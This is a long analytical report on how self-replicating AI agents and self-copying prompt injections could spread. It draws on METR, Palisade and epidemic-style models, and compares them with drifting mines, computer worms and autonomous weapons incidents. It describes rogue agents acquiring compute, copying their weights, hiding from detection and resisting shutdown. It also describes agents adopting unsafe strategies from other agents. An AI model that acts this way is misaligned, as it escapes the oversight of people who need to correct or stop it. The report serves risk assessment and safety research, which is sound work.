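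Self-copying prompts can arise without a human attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites OpenAI's report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models to resist attacks, though OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

For prompts, *a* depends mostly on how many contacts each agent has. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a paper on ideas that pass between agents, gives the rule of thumb that an idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that an encounter transmits the idea. If *p* is 20%, that means more than five others.

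The number of contacts is often a guess. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that an infected agent contacts five others per round. It multiplies this by success rates of 40% to 84% from its experiments, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections in the first round. It also assumes that owners clean only 5% of infected agents per round, so each infection lasts long enough to give an *R* of 21 to 32 over its lifetime. Even if owners cleaned half of them every round, the epidemic model would settle with 37% to 58% of agents infected. But with that much cleaning and one contact per round instead of five, its formula gives an *R* below 1 for every AI model tested. The experiments measured how often the attack worked, but whether the epidemic model predicts an epidemic depends on the assumed rates of contact and cleaning.

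Agents can also adopt a bad plan that nobody designed to spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rates at which agents invent an unsafe strategy, adopt it from others, and recover from it. In the paper's tests, agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited another agent's half-finished unsafe work. An agent that almost never starts unsafe work may therefore still readily pass it on. The researchers injected the unsafe work themselves, so they did not measure how often it arises naturally, and they did not observe it spreading through a chain of agents.

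### METR's rogue replication analysis

Much of the early work on full copies came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2023, under its earlier name ARC Evals, it proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes METR's definition, which describes agents that acquire resources, create copies of themselves and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The first test tasks were modest, such as installing an open model on a rented server and making an agent restart whenever the server did.

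METR analysed rogue replication again in November 2024. *The Closing Window* draws on METR's work from that year to describe future systems that acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. An agent has to manage every step. If it can copy itself but cannot pay for a server, *s* is close to zero, and if it can pay but cannot hide, *a* is small. *The Closing Window* adds that some agents might spread widely even if they are far from able to cause large-scale harm.

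METR later broadened its programme. Its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November of that year, describes plans to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the industry, find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to it, and measure how well automated monitoring works. In May 2026, METR reported on whether AI agents could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours discusses that report in *Landmark new METR report*. An agent inside the company that built it is already close to the weights and the GPUs, so it could skip the steps that make replication on the open internet difficult.

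### When copies help one another

The formula *R* = *a* × *s* treats each copy as if it worked alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka ask what changes if agents collaborate. They count any active AI system that can help add more systems, so the population can grow through exact copies, agents launched with stolen credentials, or the recruitment of agents that somebody else is already running.

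They begin with independent agents. Each makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability *q* (here a chance of success, not of extinction). A success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members every round. A population of *N* agents then changes by

*N* × (κ*q* − μ)

per round. This is the same threshold as before, since an agent that lasts 1/μ rounds on average has *R* = κ*q*/μ. The size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. If ten such agents would decline, so would ten thousand.

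Collaboration makes the chance of success depend on *N*. Agents can divide up a search for weaknesses and share what they find, so a larger group should succeed more often, with diminishing returns. If a laboratory has tested a group of 16, the paper's formula for the chance that a joint attempt succeeds is:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*(16)) × (*N*/16)^(−β)

The exponent β measures the gain from collaboration. In the paper's invented example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Sixteen agents have an *R* of 0.5 and would die out. The chance of success reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and a larger population grows even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in experiments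 in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

If this is right, a laboratory could test 16 agents, correctly find that they cannot sustain themselves, and then deploy a group of 1,000 that can. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities change with group size.

The figure of 463 depends heavily on β and is not an estimate for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range, the threshold in the example varies from about 1,800 agents to fewer than 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. The published data on security tasks stop at 16 agents, while OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical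 problem.

The most important assumption is probably that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the group finds a flaw in a common program, because each member can then use it on a different machine, but less sense if the group steals a password that opens one server. If every success added a fixed number of agents, losses would keep rising with the population while additions would not, and growth would level off. The model also assumes that larger groups are no easier to detect and never run short of computers. Crawley and Tanaka explore one variant in which agents get in one another's way, and the population grows only when it is between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

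### Do cost, detection and shut-off hold agents back?

Sceptics can point to the price of computing. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay that takes the threat seriously, treats the main variable as whether an agent can keep earning enough to cover its hardware, such as a dollar an hour for a GPU that costs a dollar an hour. But an agent that only breaks even can't pay for new copies. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $20 an hour and the copy earns $21. In 30 days it saves $720, and if a new copy costs $480 to set up, *R* is 1.5. A 5% rise in the hardware cost would wipe out the profit and reduce *R* to zero. Rogue agents would also compete with lawful companies running similar models on cheaper hardware, which should keep profit margins thin.

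Agents that run on stolen computing power don't have to pay rent. Crawley and Tanaka point to cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's machines to produce cryptocurrency, as a precedent. Agents could also use stolen credentials to run on rented models. But theft gives somebody a reason to investigate. If free hardware let an agent attempt three times as many copies per day, but owners found each copy four times sooner, *R* would fall.

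Open weights weaken the model provider's power in a similar way. An agent that loses its rented model can switch to another company or to a downloaded model that no company can turn off. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, which left a few providers in a strong position. Two months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade, reported that every model that completed its laboratory replication task was publicly available. Palisade still sees extra barriers for a frontier model acting on its own initiative, because the model would have to steal or recreate its weights and find much more hardware. The group expects these barriers to fall as smaller open models improve and become cheaper to run.

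Of these barriers, the two sides disagree most about detection. More copies do more things that people might notice, so removal should speed up as a population grows. But an agent that rents its model and causes no obvious harm looks much like any other web application. Separate groups of agents that used different hosts and methods would also be unlikely to fail together, so the earlier calculation for ten independent lines would apply again.

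The sceptics' arguments are stronger against runaway growth than against persistence. An agent has to overcome cost, detection and loss of access at the same time, and solving one of these problems often makes another worse. But to eliminate the agent for good, defenders have to remove every copy, including weights that are stored on a disk but not running. The essay on autonomous replication predicts that the number of agents will level off, and compares the result to an endemic virus. That seems more plausible than endless doubling, at least for agents that do not improve.

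Agents might get better at spreading, however. Eggsyntax notes that copies can change their own instruction files, and the versions that spread best will become more common. Suppose people release 1,000 copies with an *R* of 0.75. Their lines will produce about 4,000 copies before dying out. If one copy in 1,000 acquires a change that raises *R* to 1.5, about four copies will have it, and each will have a 58% chance of starting a line that lasts. Most changes would presumably do nothing or make the agent worse, and nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is close to the true rate.

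If ordinary removal failed, drastic measures would not be a reliable alternative. In a November 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer examined shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI. He found that a shutdown would face formidable technical obstacles and severely disrupt essential services. He also thought it unlikely to be fully effective, because the network has so many alternative routes.

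### What nobody has measured outside a laboratory

None of these studies measures *R* for a self-copying agent on the open internet. Researchers have measured *s* on machines and in conversations that they arranged. Nobody has published a measured value of *a*, because that requires knowing how long a copy survives when real owners, hosting companies and police may or may not be looking for it. There are removal times for older computer worms, but those programs could not change their approach.

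There are also no field measurements of what a rogue agent would earn per hour after paying for its hardware, or of how collaboration changes its chance of adding another agent. For prompts, there is no figure for how often different people's assistants read one another's documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a study that found 506 posts with prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. That count does not show how many agents obeyed the injections or passed them on.

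The errors from these gaps multiply. If researchers knew *a* and *s* each only to within a factor of three, a best estimate of *R* = 1 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 9. At 0.1, most copies would leave no successor, while at 9 a single copy could have more than 6,000 descendants in the fourth generation.

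## Mines and computer worms that harmed third parties

People released simpler things they could not call back long before AI agents existed. Naval mines drift away from where a navy laid them, and computer worms copy themselves onto machines their creators have never heard of. In most of these cases, someone tried to set a limit, such as a timer, a cap on copying or a check on the target. This section gives as much weight to how well those limits worked as to the size of the losses.

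### Mines that broke loose

A contact mine is an explosive charge that floats at or below the surface of the sea and goes off when a ship hits it. A navy can anchor it to the seabed or let it float free. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines around Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in northeastern China, to sink each other's warships. They laid 3,000 to 5,000, according to a US Navy memorandum enclosed in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). Chains held the mines in place until the chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout might see it in calm weather. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain kept the mine hidden under water.

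In September 1905 an American squadron passed the Shantung promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships destroyed by drifting mines off China between 1904 and 1906. Twelve flew the flags of countries that were not in the war (China, Britain, Germany and the United States). At least one entry, the *Nakonoura Maru*, is doubtful, because *The War in the Orient in the Light of International Law* says Russian cruisers sank it.

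China's delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1907 gave a much higher toll of 500 to 600 Chinese dead, according to Higgins's *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*. Nobody could verify his figure, because many fishing boats, junks and sampans had gone down with everyone on board. But a list of named ships would miss most such boats, and nearly two years after the war the Chinese government still had to equip coastal vessels to lift and destroy mines.

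Because nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a particular ship, the U.S. Department of State did not think that holding the warring states liable for the damage would solve the problem. It wanted mines to be designed to become harmless once adrift. At The Hague, the Netherlands proposed compensation for neutral losses, but the final treaty has no such article.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII tried to limit how long a stray mine could stay dangerous. The treaty text printed by the U.S. Department of State requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and this was the rule that addressed the mines from Port Arthur.

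The one-hour limit was a compromise. Britain and the United States wanted to ban free-floating mines. Italy wanted to let a weak ship drop them behind it while fleeing a stronger one, and proposed the limit. A German admiral objected that it made the mines useless for that purpose. The US Navy had warned in 1906 that states would argue over any phrase like "a limited time", and a fixed hour at least avoided that. In effect, the convention limited how long a weapon could stay dangerous when no radio signal could switch it off.

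Other articles greatly weakened the prohibitions in Article I. Article VI required states whose mines did not yet meet the standard to convert them "as soon as possible", but set no deadline. Britain's delegate proposed one year for unanchored mines and three for anchored ones. His proposal won 17 votes to 9, but 18 delegations abstained or were absent, and it lapsed. Higgins concluded that Article VI in effect nullified the prohibitions. Under Article VII, the convention applied only if every state fighting in a war was a party to it. Russia did not sign, and neither did China, whose people had suffered most.

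States have never strictly had to keep the rule, because the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, as Haines (2014) finds in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. In the First World War, Russia's participation alone released everyone else. *Peril from Drifting Mines*, a wartime newspaper article that takes the British side, reports a Swedish government warning that several hundred mines had broken loose near Karlskrona in the Baltic. Neutral Norway lost eight ships and 28 lives to mines in 1914 alone, though some of those mines were presumably still at anchor. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, calls the Hague rules largely unenforceable and notes the occasional use of drifting mines in the Second World War. Nobody can calculate a rate of compliance, because mines that disarm themselves on time cause no casualties to report.

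The convention did influence what lawyers expect of navies. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, lists the principles that navies must keep some control over their mines, or be able to make them safe if they lose control, and must record where they laid them. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, doubts that the convention binds states that never joined, since only 28 ratified it. But he thinks it reflects general principles that do bind them. The convention requires mines to be cleared after a war, and he would extend that duty to sea drones that a navy has moored off an enemy's coast and programmed to attack certain ships.

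Stray mines still reach neutral ships, and it is still hard to tell who laid them. The Estonian cargo ship *Helt* sank near Odesa in March 2022, allegedly after a drifting mine struck it, and explosions damaged at least three neutral merchant ships in the Black Sea in autumn 2023. Russia and Ukraine blame each other. Ukraine also says that Russia seized some of its mines in Crimea in 2014, so even a maker's mark on a fragment might not show who laid the mine. In July 2026 a ship carrying coal was damaged off Romania, and preliminary assessments did not establish whether a mine or a sea drone was responsible (Popescu, 2026, *Second Black Sea shipping incident in days as cargo vessel damaged*).

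During its 2026 war with the United States, Iran reportedly laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz from small boats, in the dark and without mapping them. Some of the mines drifted. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* argues that Iran could not meet its duty to make them harmless because it could not find them. Estimates of their number ranged from about a dozen in March, according to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships*, to about 80 in June, a figure the Greek site Newsit attributes to the International Maritime Organization. In August the US declared the international lanes clear. PortNews' *US Navy clears all mines from international waters in Strait of Hormuz* reported that oil shipments were then about 5 million barrels a day, compared with more than 20 million before the war, and that a maritime warning centre still rated the threat as severe because of drifting or uncharted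 mines.

Mines caused only part of that drop, since Iran also attacked merchant ships directly. The mines did not have to explode often to keep shipowners away, because nobody could tell the owners where the mines were. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported, without independent confirmation, a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that three tankers had hit mines in the strait within a day.

### The Morris worm

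Unlike a mine, which can harm only the ships near it when it explodes, a worm can repeat its damage on every machine it reaches.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) wrote that he wanted to show how poor network security was, and meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm, which deleted nothing, entered computers through a bug in an email program, a bug in a program for looking up users, links that let users of one machine use another without a password, and guessed passwords.

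Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each copy check whether the machine already had one. An administrator could have kept the worm off a clean machine by making it always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine. A machine that answered yes 70 times would end up with ten extra copies, all competing for its processor and looking for more machines to infect. Restarting a computer killed the worm, but another infected machine could soon reinfect it.

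Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or slowed to a standstill. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that someone had supposed there were about 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The appeals court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking a hacker, estimated the total cost at $100,000 to $10 million.

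Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Stuxnet's narrow payload

VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 on a customer's computers in Iran. David Sanger of *The New York Times* later reported that the United States and Israel had built it to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. Neither government has officially acknowledged this. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks and then across local networks.

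The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. On nearly all of them, the worm did nothing except try to spread. It tampered with motors only where it found a particular model of Siemens industrial controller connected to at least 33 motor drives that came from either of two manufacturers and ran at unusually high frequencies. It then sped the motors up and later slowed them almost to a stop. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

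Stuxnet's builders also tried to limit its spread. By default, an infected USB stick could infect only three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. The three-computer limit did not apply to copies that spread over a network. Sanger's sources said a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet in its network in 2010 and told *The Wall Street Journal* two years later that it had suffered no harm.

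Companies that were not targets still had to search for Stuxnet and remove it, and nobody seems to have added up the cost. Within weeks of the worm's discovery, criminals were also using their own malware to exploit one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used. Stuxnet's check on its target could not prevent this, because anyone who obtained a copy could study how the worm got in.

### WannaCry

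WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had reportedly developed the method of exploiting it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published that method in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The American and British governments blamed North Korean hackers, who presumably wanted money, but victims had paid only about $140,000 by August.

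Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries within days, including the carmaker Renault and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. The best records come from English hospitals. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Only 34 of these had infected computers. The other 46 were disrupted because they shut down systems as a precaution or relied on another organisation's systems. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of more than 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for repairing and upgrading computers afterwards. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in deaths.

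The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated worldwide losses of $4 billion. It published the estimate within days of the outbreak, before most victims could have known their costs, so it came from a model rather than a tally of reported losses.

A feature of the worm's design accidentally limited the damage. Before doing anything else, the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it stopped if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for about $11 on the afternoon of the attack, not knowing that this would halt the worm. Its creators may have included the check to detect when researchers were running the worm in a sandbox.

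Hutchins's switch didn't repair the flaw, and somebody could remove the check and release the worm again. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry spread through the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after the company connected an infected new machine to its network. TSMC expected the outbreak to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. Like WannaCry, it displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no means of restoring the data. The United States has charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the attack. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used, and sent the worm out as an update.

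Any foreign company with an office in Ukraine might have M.E.Doc on a computer there. NotPetya spread from that computer through the company's internal network by exploiting the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also took passwords from each machine's memory, which let it into computers that had Microsoft's patch for the flaw. According to court findings, it infected about 10,000 machines at the American drug company Merck in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft.

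It is unclear whether the attackers wanted to hurt companies outside Ukraine. They chose an entry point used mostly in Ukraine, but put nothing in the worm to keep it there. Nobody switched the worm off. The outbreak faded largely because the worm restarted each machine about an hour after infecting it and left the disk unreadable, so the machine could no longer infect others. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week after the outbreak began.

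The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. All its copies of the data that controlled access to its network were gone except one, in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who told this story in *Wired* in 2018, also collected the largest known company losses:

| Company | Business | Estimated loss |
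|---|---|---|
| Merck | Drugs | $870 million |
| FedEx (its subsidiary TNT Express) | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

These losses add up to about $2.3 billion. The usually quoted total, $10 billion, is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg and described as rough. Stock-exchange rules push large companies to disclose such losses, but small firms in Ukraine had no comparable duty, and their share is probably the least certain part of the total.

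The worm also hurt companies whose computers it never touched. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva compared customers of the affected firms with similar companies that had other suppliers. They estimated that the customers' lost profits were about four times the losses the affected firms reported. The estimate depends on the two groups being alike in other respects, but it is plausible that the customers lost money, since a factory waiting for a container loses money even if its own computers work.

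Merck claimed $1.4 billion in losses under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian accounting-software company, even if Russia was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez had sued its insurer, Zurich, over a similar refusal, and settled in 2022 without a ruling.

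The victories may not help later victims. Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, told its members to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks, starting in March 2023. A company with such a policy might have to cover its own losses from an attack aimed at another country.

### Similar reach, very different harm

Stuxnet infected about 40,000 computers outside Iran, roughly as many as NotPetya infected at Merck alone. Merck's claim came to about $35,000 per machine. No company outside Iran is known to have lost machinery to Stuxnet, so its victims there mostly paid to look for it and remove it. Stuxnet circulated for much longer than NotPetya but did less harm outside Iran because its payload kept the rate of harmful actions per copy close to zero.

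Such restraint requires detailed knowledge of the target. Stuxnet's builders knew the make and number of the motor drives in one particular plant, but most attackers do not know their target that well. Extortionists have no reason to spare anyone who might pay. A limit must also withstand interference. Morris weakened the limit in his worm because he expected administrators to exploit it, and Hutchins could stop WannaCry only because its creators had left a switch that a stranger could use.

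### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

None of this code learned. Once administrators had closed the four routes Morris's worm used, no copy could spread further, and a computer with Microsoft's March 2017 patch was safe from WannaCry's method of spreading. NotPetya was harder to stop because it had a second method, but that method was also fixed. An AI agent could look for a new way in when the old one failed, and researchers have begun to test AI-driven worms in laboratories. But an agent would have to find hardware that can run its model or rent access to a model, while the old worms were small programs that could run on almost any vulnerable computer. Agents could therefore cause larger or smaller losses than the worms of 2017 did.

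These cases also can't show how likely a release is to end badly, because people remember them for having spread. Nobody keeps a list of the worms that stopped after infecting a few machines, and even a worm whose reproduction number is above 1 often dies out early by chance. If four worms became famous, the historical record would look much the same whether programmers had released ten or a thousand.

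## Weapons that struck or strayed against their operators' intent

An accident with a contact mine raises fewer questions for investigators because the mine explodes on contact, without identifying its target. After an accident with a more complex weapon, they need to know how the software classified the target, what the crew could see and how much time the crew had, and they rarely find out all of it. The fullest official findings on a weapon that picked the wrong target are more than twenty years old and concern the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft.

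### Patriot batteries that fired on allied aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main job of the Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, computers in a battery's control station classify each approaching object and show the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded challenge, which a friendly plane's transponder should answer automatically.

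On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the soldiers had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* noted that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the soldiers had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules. A British board of inquiry also criticised the Patriot's software because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

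On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and attacked it.

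The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several causes. The coded challenge had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The batteries exchanged little information with other radars, so a crew could not easily check a doubtful icon against another source. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. This reliance on automation made sense against a mass missile attack, where people would be too slow, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. It also said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

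A system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still make a large share of its attacks on friendly ones if enemy targets are rare enough. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriots shot down two of the planes, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Over the same period, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Two of the 11 targets in these engagements were therefore friendly planes.

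In automatic mode, the battery that hit the F/A-18 was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, but they had to make it in a minute and relied largely on the software. The three dead were allied aircrew rather than third parties, but a civilian plane would also have been unable to answer with a military code.

### A jammed gun at Lohatla

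On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired on the soldiers beside it. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports nine dead and 15 wounded. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight guns had stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and that technicians had just repaired the one that malfunctioned. It was also the soldiers' first day with live ammunition in the exercise, according to *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007).

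The first press accounts described a gun out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote in *9 killed in army horror* that the "computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. *Wired*'s defence blog used the headline "Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14". In the official account, however, the gun turned 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds, which would have left nobody time to intervene. Lekota had earlier told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. Guns of this type fire about 18 shells a second, so eight shells would take nearly half a second, and the two seconds presumably include the turn.

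A military board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical failure and cleared the software and the crew. A connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The inquiry learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, was sure there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. According to an official parliamentary reply recorded by the People's Assembly, the military had halted all firing of 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause.

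If the official finding is right, Lohatla was a loss of control but not a failure of autonomy, because the gun did not select anybody as a target. The remedy Young described was a metal part. The case is also a reason to treat early reports with caution, because journalists knew that the gun had a computer and had killed its own side, and some of them guessed the rest.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

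The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, but KPBS (2021) noted that it can also operate autonomously and that its maker, STM, advertised machine learning and real-time image processing.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the passage that made the Kargu-2 drone famous. The passage concerns a March 2020 offensive in which Turkish-backed government forces drove Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

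That last point describes a capability. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked with its link off or that its software chose the target. Because of the word "or", the passage does not make clear whether the Kargu-2 or larger, remotely piloted drones did the hunting. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed out within weeks of the first headlines that the panel did not say a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

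Many other accounts went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* kept the "may" but added deaths, and the rest of its headline said there had been no human input. Even a careful article in *The Verge*, which Rešlová also reprints, seems to have misread the panel's text when it said that the drones had caused "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces. In that text, the sentence with those words directly follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to those systems.

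STM denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, although STM's advertising had suggested it could. Wreckage might not show whether an attack was autonomous. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone weapons, told *The Verge* that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same under autonomous and manual control. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, so no one could have identified the weapon from a body or a burnt truck. The Libyan case is therefore unconfirmed as an autonomous attack, and it cannot count as a malfunction because nobody has alleged that the drones did anything their users did not want.

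### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers about two years earlier. He said a unit had launched ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. As OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* retells his account, the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them.

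Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut the link to their operators themselves, as part of the test. Some accounts say that the drones lost contact, which makes it sound like a malfunction. Once the link was cut, the unit could neither direct the drones nor see what they were doing. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the unit accepted this in advance, knowing that anything in the area would die. Nothing in his description suggests that the software would have spared civilians if any had been there.

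There is no footage of the attacks, and the public has seen no physical evidence. Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and they found what Kokhanovskyy described as several soldiers and one truck. The unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. That is a reasonable guess, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on the same front. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was not present at the test. Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test, and Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons.

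The test may well have happened as he said, but even the people who ran it could not know what each drone had attacked, or whether any had attacked something it should not have.

### The drone without an antenna in Zaporizhzhia

A small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student, in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that Ukrainian specialists had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered.

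Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, adds that the drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

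The missing antennas rule out a pilot with a radio, but the drone could have flown to stored coordinates without choosing a target itself. The computer could also have been there only for navigation, since Ukrainian officials found terrain images on it that would help the drone follow landmarks. The best evidence that the software chose a target is the code. Officials said the memory was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise, including propane tanks. No outside expert has published an analysis of that code. Still, the drone was probably autonomous, because the camera, the computer and the reported code are all consistent with that, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

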